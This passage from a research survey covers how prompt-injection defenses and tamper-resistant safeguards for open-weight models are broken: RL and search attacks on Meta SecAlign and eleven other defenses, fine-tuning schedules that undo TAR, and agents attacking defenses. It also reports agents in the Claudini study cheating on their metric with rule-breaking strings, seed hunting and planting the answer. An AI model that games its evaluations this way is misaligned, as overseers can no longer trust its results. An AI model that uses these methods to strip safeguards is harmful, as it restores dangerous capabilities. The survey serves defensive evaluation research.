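*Learning to Inject* (2026), by Xin Chen, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, describes another reinforcement-learning attack, which assumes the attacker has less access and makes fewer queries. Its success rate reached 21.88% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where attacks from fixed templates failed completely. Nasr and colleagues included Meta SecAlign among the twelve defenses they tested, and AI agents have since designed attacks on it.

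### Harmless text that the defense discards

An ASR measures only how often the model obeys the planted instruction. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also measures what happens to the text containing it. Suppose a user wants a set of product reviews translated, and one reviewer has written that readers should ignore the other reviews. A model can obey that sentence, translate it like the rest, or leave it out. The last two responses both count as secure, but only a translation that keeps the sentence is faithful to the original.

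The benchmark has 1,168 examples designed so that these three responses produce different outputs. Security is the share of examples in which the model does not obey the planted instruction, and fidelity is the share in which it does not drop the text. Hermon and colleagues call the defense SecAlign, but they tested it on the same two base models that Meta SecAlign uses.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
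|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B + SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B + SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |

The defense therefore made the 70B model drop about 29% of the text it should have kept, up from 3.5%. This is probably because the preferred answers in its training come from clean data, so they never contain any trace of the planted instruction. In a translation task, the training rewards the model for leaving that instruction out.

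Chen and colleagues had found almost no loss of usefulness, partly because most of their tests contain no planted instructions. Dropping the text may also be the right choice in some products. An assistant that makes payments loses little by skipping a suspicious sentence, but a translation service is supposed to translate every sentence.

The defense resisted some attacks by dropping text and others by handling it correctly as data. Hermon and colleagues looked at 574 examples in which the undefended 8B model had obeyed the planted instruction. With SecAlign, the model handled the text correctly in 54% of them and dropped it in 37%. With Defensive Tokens, a rival defense with a similar security score, it handled the text correctly in 27% and dropped it in 60%.

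### How the attacks affected later defenses

The attacks changed how the developers tested and described Meta SecAlign. In the February 2026 paper, they tried the imitation markers because *A Critical Evaluation* had shown that such markers could break models with public weights. They also cited the attention attack, RL-Hammer and the twelve-defense study. They acknowledged that their model was still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and described the threat of prompt injection as "far from being solved."

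The training recipe did not change in response. The July 2025 version already had the random positions and self-generated answers, and the February 2026 version gives the same number of examples and the same learning rates. Chen and colleagues list defending against stronger attacks as future work.

Other researchers have started to use the attacks. *PISmith* (2026), a reinforcement-learning tool for testing prompt-injection defenses, cites RL-Hammer. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a defense that trains agents on their past failures, describes a test in which RL-Hammer got an undefended Llama 8B to transfer $500 but failed against the defended version. The test covers a single case after 20 rounds of training, half as many as Wen and colleagues used, so it is weak evidence that the defense withstands the attack.

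It is also unclear how much of this required a public release. Wen's team included two of the defense's developers, who could have attacked it privately, and Pandya's team got the earlier models from their developers. But private access would have depended on the developers' cooperation, and other teams could not have checked the results as easily.

Hermon and colleagues provide the best example of outsiders improving the defense. They trained the 8B SecAlign checkpoint further with DPO, this time ranking answers that kept the planted text as data first, answers that dropped it second, and answers that obeyed it last. On 273 editing tasks of a kind absent from the new training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, close to the undefended model's 83.9%. Security rose from 98.9% to 99.3%.

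The retrained model avoided most of the loss without becoming less secure on these tests. But the tests used a fixed set of planted instructions, and the accompanying paper, *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), leaves adaptive attacks to future work. The original Meta SecAlign had also scored well until someone trained an attacker against it.

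## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning of public weights

Meta SecAlign protects the person who runs the model, so that person has no reason to train the defense away. A safeguard against misuse is more vulnerable, because the person who downloads the weights may be the attacker. A few steps of further training (fine-tuning) remove ordinary refusal training. Filters and monitoring don't help either, because a developer can't control the inputs and outputs of a model that other people run themselves, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out.

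Some developers therefore try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Unlike most defenses, these safeguards include retraining in their threat model, so anyone with the checkpoint can test the claim directly. The claim still needs limits. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares it to the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

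### How TAR trains against fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) as the first safeguard for language models to withstand a wide variety of fine-tuning attacks. Six of the researchers had also worked on circuit breakers. The threat model assumes an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 training steps, since someone with a large share of the computing power used for the original training could build a model with no safeguards at all. It does not cover jailbreaks.

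The main version of TAR is meant to keep knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons out of a model. The team measured this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The safeguard works if the model still scores about 25% after an attacker has retrained it.

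Training begins with a simpler safeguard that pushes the model's internal states on the restricted topic toward random vectors. The main loop then runs 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, mostly on restricted text, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how sure the copy is of the next token in restricted text that it has not trained on.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave the copy less sure.
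4. In the same adjustment, penalize any damage to the model's handling of harmless text.
5. Discard the copy.

The weights *θ* should minimize

*λ*₁ · E[ *L*_TR(attack(*θ*)) ] + *λ*₂ · *L*_retain(*θ*)

where *L*_TR penalizes the attacker's success, averaged over several simulated attacks, and *L*_retain penalizes damage to harmless abilities. An exact gradient of the first term would have to pass through every training step of the attack, which may not be feasible. The team instead writes attack(*θ*) as *θ* + Δ and treats the change Δ as a constant. The gradient at the attacked copy then serves as the gradient for the original. BPDA, the method that broke many image defenses, relies on the same kind of approximation.

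Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. They then maximized entropy instead, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when the attacked copy of the model assigns every next token the same probability. With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is ln(128,256), or 11.76. In training, maximizing entropy kept the simulated attacker's loss high throughout the attack.

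### What the developers reported

The current version of the paper tests TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other topics, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP, so lower is better for the defender. RMU, an earlier unlearning method, tries to remove knowledge from a trained model.

| Topic | No defense | RMU before attack | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
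|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 10.6 percentage points on average. The team could trade general knowledge for more resistance to attack by raising *λ*₁. Raising it from 1 to 4 reduced accuracy after the biology attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%.

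A second version, meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning, was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks with harmful conversations, jailbreaks from HarmBench succeeded on 63.9% of requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3. The same attacks raised the success rate against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 from 1.4% to 84.8%. Retraining is outside the threat model of circuit breakers, but the result shows that resistance to jailbreaks implies little about resistance to fine-tuning.

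The first version of the TAR paper had claimed more, namely resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The team released code on August 1, 2024, and the models and its attack code six days later, according to the project's code page, *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* (2024).

### The same attacks, run again

Qi's team, from Princeton and Google, included Nicholas Carlini, who had broken Sabre a few months earlier. The team tested TAR's public biology checkpoint using only fine-tuning, as TAR's threat model requires.

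The smallest change was to the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. Qi and colleagues took three of the developers' own attacks and ran each five times with the developers' code. The TAR paper had reported two as complete failures and one as a partial success, at about 45% accuracy. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The published figures were also within the range of the reruns, so the TAR paper had described its own runs accurately. But an attacker with a private copy can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

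The choice of training software mattered too. When Qi and colleagues rewrote the attacks with a widely used library, they generally became more reliable.

The team then looked at why some attacks failed. The TAR checkpoint produced enormous gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the resulting updates probably damaged the copy so badly that it stopped learning. A training schedule with a gentler start avoided the problem, used no more computation than the original attacks, and largely restored the model's accuracy every time. Some 2018 image defenses had relied on exploding gradients in much the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their loss to avoid a defense that acted only in the first steps, yet the finished model still seemed to depend on disrupting those steps.

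Training on text that TAR's developers had classed as harmless also restored much of the model's accuracy on the restricted questions. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model had never lost the knowledge, because it could not have relearned it from text that didn't contain it. This inference is slightly weaker because the developers had used another language model to sort the texts into cell biology and everything else, and some useful biology may have been classed as harmless.

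The safeguard in the first TAR checkpoint could be bypassed without retraining. The model scored near 25% when testers gave it the questions as plain text and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and read its full answers.

Their last objection is that an average can hide the attacks that work. Of the 28 original attacks, 20 used the same method on the same data with different settings. Only two trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, and both teams found that these two largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%, and the safeguard would look successful even though an attacker would use one of the two stronger attacks.

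Qi and colleagues found similar problems in RepNoise, a 2024 safeguard that tries to turn a model's internal states on harmful requests into noise. Its developers had tested it without randomness. When the data order varied, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as undefended Llama 2 at two of the three training speeds. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behavior, which is clearer evidence than the TAR result that the model still contained the harmful information. Using the public code, Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the training and attack data. When they removed the overlap, they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

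### The developers' reply and the second checkpoint

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed several of these findings and corrected their work. They found that the conversations meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a significant amount of restricted material, which explained why the first checkpoint answered questions in chat format. On October 14, 2024, they announced a retrained model, TAR-Bio-v2, that no longer had this weakness.

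They also found that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the data orders in their tests were ones the simulated attacker had already used in training. After fixing this, they too saw results vary between runs of 1,000 steps. They now claim consistent resistance for 500 steps and average each attack's results over three runs.

The reruns by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they refute the original claim more directly than the revised one. But the 26 attacks behind the revised claim don't include the gentler schedule, which was the most reliable attack on the second checkpoint. Testing it would be useful because TAR, like R2D2, protects best against attacks that resemble those in its training. One type of attack, which mixed harmless and restricted text, reached 58.7% accuracy before the developers added a version of it to TAR's training and 29.7% afterward.

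The second checkpoint also cost more than the MMLU figure suggests. Qi and colleagues ran both checkpoints on a wider set of tests, with these results in percent:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

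MMLU only requires the model to pick a letter, but on tests that required writing, TAR's output was often nonsense. The second checkpoint frequently produced nonsense even for questions as basic as what microbiology is. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could make a model strongly tamper-resistant by overwriting it with noise, but that the model would then be useless. These scores suggest that TAR had moved partway toward that outcome. It also answered more harmful requests than ordinary Llama-3, perhaps because the new training had weakened its existing refusals.

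### Unlearning models

TAR at least made some attacks harder. The older unlearning methods in the developers' comparison did much worse. A biology attack on one of them, LLMU, needed fewer than 20 steps to get the model answering the restricted questions again.

Two other papers reached similar conclusions. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied additional unlearning methods in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Qi and colleagues cite that paper as finding, similarly to their own, that the supposedly removed information remains. At least three people worked on both papers, so the agreement isn't fully independent. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) released 64 models to support research on removing capabilities and concluded that "even defenses designed to make models robust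 to tampering can be easily undone."

An attacker may not need to train a model that still contains harmful knowledge. Kuo and colleagues argue that safeguards such as TAR rest on the assumption that an attacker must teach the model harmful behavior, when a pretrained model already contains much harmful knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete test, because someone who runs a model can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

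Comparing the safeguards is hard when each team picks its own attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a shared set of attacks and tests. The set would catch a safeguard that works against only one training program, although developers could eventually tune their safeguards to it.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. Fine-tuning can't revive knowledge the model never learned, so an attacker would have to teach it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest leap in tamper resistance but adds that such safeguards are still very easy to get around.

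A developer can't apply data filtering to a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Filtering also can't stop a user from pasting the removed text into a prompt. And training on a great deal of harmless biology gives a model much of the background it needs to learn the removed material quickly.

The team released both filtered and unfiltered models, so outsiders could compare them. For *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned one model of each kind, both with 6.9 billion weights, on biology questions from WMDP. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. His new team suspected that the speed of an attack depends partly on how a model happens to store its abilities, not only on what it knows.

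Two versions of a model can give the same answers yet learn at very different speeds, as a model with only two weights shows. Its output is *a* · *b*, and a small training step changes the output in proportion to *a*² + *b*². With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the output is 1 and the sum is 2. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, the output is still 1 but the sum is about 100, so the same step moves the output about 50 times as far. No test of the model's answers could reveal this difference.

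Large language models allow similar changes. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in each model without altering its outputs, which requires no training or data. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps and averaged three runs. The last column gives the median number of steps before the model first scored 60% on the questions it was training on.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to 60% |
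|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The last row shows a serious problem with measuring tamper resistance in training steps. The slowed model was trained on all the dangerous text, yet it looked more resistant than the filtered one. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. An attacker could also reverse the rescaling as easily as the developer applied it.

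Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artifact of how the models store their abilities. Their figures support this less well. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the questions it had trained on, but it could have memorized those. On new questions it scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered model. The original gap was almost 15 points, and with only three runs, the remaining 6 could be chance or a real effect of filtering. The comparison also speeds up only the filtered model. An attacker would choose the fastest version of either model, so the fairest way to measure filtering is to compare both at their fastest. The result covers one pair of models and one short attack.

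### What a release hands out

A developer who publishes a model also distributes whatever capability remains in it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge of their own method that nobody can "unrelease" a model and that a broken safeguard stays broken. When outsiders found the flaw in the first TAR checkpoint, the team could publish a better one but could not repair the copies people had already downloaded.

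How much attackers gain by breaking a released safeguard depends on what they could get elsewhere. Meta had already published Llama-3-8B-Instruct without TAR, so an attacker who broke TAR ended up with a damaged version of a free model. O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered model alongside the filtered one. Both releases therefore let testers attack a real defense while giving attackers very little.

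The balance would change if a developer relied on such a safeguard to justify publishing a far more capable model, because the first person to break the safeguard would gain capabilities that nobody outside the company had before. The developer can fine-tune the model before release and measure what an attacker would get. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to be the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone has reported such a test.

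## Re-testing many published defenses at once, by researchers and by AI agents

Small teams carried out the attacks on TAR, Meta SecAlign and the other defenses described so far, mostly working on one or two defenses at a time, so it is hard to tell whether those defenses were unusually weak. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, reported attacks on twelve defenses in a single study. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% for most of them. They later presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference. Other teams have used AI agents, which can attack a published defense for a few dollars if its code still runs.

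### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The team chose defenses that work in different ways: three prompts, three training methods, four safeguard classifiers, and two systems that rely on a secret. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed, choosing among gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

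In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model first read the method section of the defense's paper. It then had five attempts at each task, received the target's reply and a score after each one, and kept the best attempt. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions per task and used the scores to update the attacking model's weights. Outsiders can't repeat this part of the study exactly because the attacking model was closed and had no safety training.

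The table lists all twelve defenses. For the seven tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model (Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, the four classifiers and MELON), the team measured the earlier ASR itself, using the fixed attack from the AI agent benchmark AgentDojo. The other earlier figures come from the developers. A dash means the study gives the figure only in a chart.

| Defense | Earlier ASR | New ASR | What the automated attack could see | What the team ran |
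|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (a prompt that marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | Replies and tool calls | Its own implementation |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | Replies and tool calls | Its own implementation |
| RPO (a prompt optimized against known attacks) | – | 98% | Probabilities | Not stated |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8% (Llama-3), 9.8% (Mistral) | 100% | Probabilities | Not stated |
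| StruQ | – | 100% | Probabilities | Not stated |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 2% | 96% | Replies and tool calls | The developers' model |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | Replies, tool calls, the classifier's score and verdict | The developer's classifier |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | The same | The developer's classifier |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | The same | Not stated |
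| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | The same | Google's proprietary product |
| Data Sentinel | Near 0% | Over 80% | Probabilities | Not stated |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | Replies and tool calls | Not stated |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the scores are not comparable across defenses, because they generally tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used. StruQ's 100% is the share of cases in which the model produced a word the attacker had chosen, while PIGuard's 71% is the share in which an agent carried out an unwanted action, such as sending an email to a stranger. PIGuard's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is the better defense.

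The figure for Data Sentinel isn't strictly an attack success rate. This defense asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, so the system rejects the text. An attacker therefore has to divert the main model without diverting the detector. In one example, the user wanted the sentiment of a text, and the attacker wanted the model to label the text as spam or normal. The attacker's text described the spam label as the main task and the sentiment as a clue to it. The team's attacks got past the detector every time. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

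The 100% success rate against circuit breakers is hard to interpret because the study doesn't specify whether it reflects five tries or 160 (32 sessions of five). If each try independently had a 3.8% chance of success, five tries would produce at least one success only 18% of the time, which would explain little of the rise to 100%, while 160 tries would do so 99.8% of the time. Even with 160 tries, repetition alone probably didn't produce the 100%, since circuit breakers blocked some requests much more reliably than others. The earlier embedding-space attack succeeded on about half of all requests with a single judged response for each. That result is cleaner evidence against the defense, although the attack is further from anything a chat user could do.

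### Comparing each defense with no defense

The AgentDojo experiments are more informative than the table above because they include the same models without a defense. The team used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks and allowed the search attack 800 queries for each pair. The last column below gives the share of ordinary user tasks the system completed.

| System | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
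|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro + Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro + PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini + Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini + PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

With no defense, GPT-5 Mini had an ASR of 0% under the fixed attack and 75% under the search attack. A developer who tested a new defense on this model with the fixed attack would have reported a perfect result even if the defense did nothing.

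The search took a median of 37 queries against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against ordinary Llama. These medians exclude tasks on which the search failed, so they slightly understate the difference. Even so, 37 queries is a small obstacle for an attacker.

According to Nasr and colleagues, the two prompt defenses in these experiments gave no more protection than having no defense. This is true for Gemini, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 of the 80 tasks. Part of that difference could be chance, because the search varies a lot between runs and the team ran it once per task. The team expects a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

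PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it flagged so much harmless text that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. A version tuned to raise fewer false alarms might well let more attacks through.

The twelve defenses also leave out a promising kind, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a step. CaMeL, developed partly by the same researchers, works this way. The team skipped such systems because the attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen tasks, and noted that the approach suits only some kinds of work. Their results are strong evidence against the defenses of 2025 that relied on prompts, classifiers or training, but little evidence about defenses that restrict what an agent can do.

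### The human contest

For the fourth kind of attack, the team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defenses. Contestants typed text into a web page, and the system planted it in the data an AI agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The scoring rewarded short attacks, to encourage new ideas rather than combinations of known tricks.

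Contestants beat every challenge, succeeding 265 times against Spotlighting, 178 times against prompt sandwiching and 69 times against MELON. They didn't know the names of the models or whether a defense was present.

On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack tried, at least one contestant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and an automated search were about equally good, and the contestants' advantage came largely from how many of them there were.

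A public release can have the same advantage, because anyone curious about the model can test it, which can bring in more ideas than inviting three experts would. The contest also shows that a developer can get many people to test a model without publishing its weights, as long as someone pays for the prizes and computing.

### What the testers needed from the developers

Gradients mattered very little in this study. The team used them only against RPO, where they gave an attack success rate of 96%, and the reinforcement-learning attack reached 98% without them. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend searching through text instead. For eight of the twelve defenses, the automated attack needed only the system's outputs and actions, plus the classifier's score where there was one. The other four attacks used probabilities, which some hosted services also provide.

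This suggests that testers benefit more from a copy they can run, or at least query freely, than from access to gradients. The team advises academic developers to publish the code and provide an easy way for people to interact with the defense. This overlaps with the 2019 guide's request for a script that runs the whole defense with one command, but the newer advice is meant to help human attackers as well as programs.

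The team wrote its own versions of Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which are short prompts. RPO is also a prompt, but an optimization run produced its wording, so a tester would have to obtain that wording or repeat the run.

Without the weights of a trained defense, a tester has to train it again. This takes only minutes or hours for circuit breakers and Meta SecAlign, but the developer can then object, as Sabre's developers did, that the copy differs from the original. Developers could raise the same objection to the tests by Nasr and colleagues, who don't state for half of the twelve defenses whether they ran the developers' files or their own version. A small difference in training is unlikely to matter much when the attack success rate is 100%, but it could matter for PIGuard, where the rate was 71%.

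Model Armor is an exception to the case for release, because Google keeps it proprietary and the search attack still got past it on 90% of the tasks with Gemini. Several members of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and an outside group might not have received the classifier's confidence score as easily. But withholding the classifier's weights did not protect it from an attacker who could see its score for each attempt.

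### AI agents against published image defenses

The twelve-defense study took a large team and hundreds of contestants. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of this work an AI agent can do alone. An agent here is a language model that can read and write files, run code, and choose its next step based on the results. The benchmark uses image-classifier defenses, which have been public for longer than defenses for chat models and are easier to score. The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images that stay within the usual limit ε. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

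Assembling the benchmark also tested how useful released code is. The researchers searched roughly 612,000 papers from the previous ten years and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defenses and came with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they got the code working for only 46 papers, or 22%. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training the model. The team stresses that these failures don't mean the papers are wrong.

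An installation guide and a trained model, both of which the 2019 guide recommended releasing, would have prevented many of these failures. The 22% figure also suggests that the 80% of backdoor-defense papers that provide source code is a poor measure of how many defenses an outsider can test, although some of that code is newer and may run better.

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. The team added 24 defenses from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. The course contains real defenses from the literature, rewritten to be as short and clear as possible, so they resemble homework exercises. Carlini and colleagues reported higher scores in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025 than in the March version, with a newer model and an ensemble of several agents.

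| Agent | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble | 87% | 37% |

A model's performance on the exercises is a poor predictor of how well it attacks real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

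### Why research code was harder

The March version divides the attack into four steps, so it shows where the agents got stuck. The figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real implementations.

1. Get the defense to take an image in a standard numerical form and return its prediction. The agent managed this for 31 defenses.
2. Make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it has a gradient. It managed this for 22.
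3. Take one step along the gradient and check that it helps the attack. It managed this for 13.
4. Extend the single step to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many. It managed this for 11.

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before the agent began attacking. Many defenses alter the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into operations a gradient can pass through. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct version but didn't realize it, because the outputs never matched the original's exactly.

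Later failures were closer to the problems human testers had faced. In one case, the agent couldn't differentiate part of a defense, so it invented a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. The calculation then ran without errors but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take the steps but never found a way to fix the gradient, something human attackers had been doing with BPDA since 2018.

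Sixteen of the 51 implementations use the first release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. No agent in the March version broke any of them, because the agents kept calling functions that the old release doesn't have. Leaving out those 16 raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%.

Much of the gap between 87% and 37% therefore has little to do with how well the defenses resist attack. A defense can score better on this benchmark because its code is untidy and uses an old library. This accidental protection disappears once a person or a more capable agent tidies the code. The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

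The results also support releasing code, because giving the agents the paper as well as the code didn't help them and sometimes made them do worse. This was partly because the agents usually got stuck before the paper's ideas could have helped. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that code was more helpful to human testers than a paper's imperfect description of it.

Breaking a defense in the benchmark doesn't fully refute the published version, because the team had to simplify some of the defenses or guess their settings. Attacks on some of them had already been published, and the models may have seen these in training. That probably didn't inflate the scores much, since the success rate hardly changed when the researchers gave the agent the attack paper itself.

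Agents have since attacked language-model defenses as well. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes coding assistants such as Claude Code reading the source code of three prompt-injection defenses, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions in the code and wrote plain-language attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Publishing code reveals more than usual for Data Sentinel and MELON because they depend on a secret, although under Kerckhoffs's principle that dependence is a flaw in their design.

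### Agents that design new attacks

In *AutoAdvExBench*, agents mostly applied known attacks to new code. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, had agents improve the attacks themselves. Each agent had a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a script that measured how well any algorithm performed with a fixed amount of computation. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it with the script and repeated the process, producing 124 versions in one run.

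All of these algorithms look for a short string that makes a model produce a chosen output, as GCG does, and most of them need the weights. In the main experiment, the chosen outputs were random tokens. Producing them doesn't involve safety training, so the experiment measures only how good the search is. On new targets, the best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 0.26. The best existing method had a loss of 4.02 with its original settings and 2.45 after Optuna, an automatic tuning program, adjusted them.

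The agents did this mainly by combining published ideas. Claude's best algorithm builds on a method called ADC. While GCG replaces one whole token at a time, ADC starts with a weighted mixture of many tokens at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, gradually narrowing each mixture to a single token. Claude added a second published technique, which rescales the gradient inside the model, and changed how the algorithm combines parallel searches. ADC averages their losses, so with 16 searches each one gets a sixteenth of the gradient it would get alone, and the right step size depends on the number of searches. Claude's version adds the losses instead, so the right step size no longer depends on that number.

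Panfilov and colleagues say they saw no fundamentally new idea in the agents' work. They regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because the agents could only run complete attacks and could not investigate half-finished ones.

The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and trying many random seeds until one did well. Its measured loss fell sharply, but the algorithms were no better on new targets. An agent running GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could place the required output in the starting string. That version had the lowest loss of any, but it did worse on Meta SecAlign than the tuned existing methods. Anyone who uses agents to test a defense still has to check the agents' successes on fresh examples, as Nasr and colleagues checked their own by hand.

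### Results on GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Meta SecAlign

The team tried the agents' algorithms on two defenses with public weights. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an OpenAI classifier that writes out its reasoning about a text before judging it. The attacker adds a string to a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons so that the classifier passes it as safe. In the test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the attacker plants an instruction in the data and optimizes 20 extra tokens to make the model write "Hacked".

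Panfilov and colleagues first published one set of figures and later replaced it with another:

| Target | First version: agents' best | First version: existing attacks | Later version: agents' best | Later version: existing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40% | At most 10% | 80% | Under 50% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 82% |

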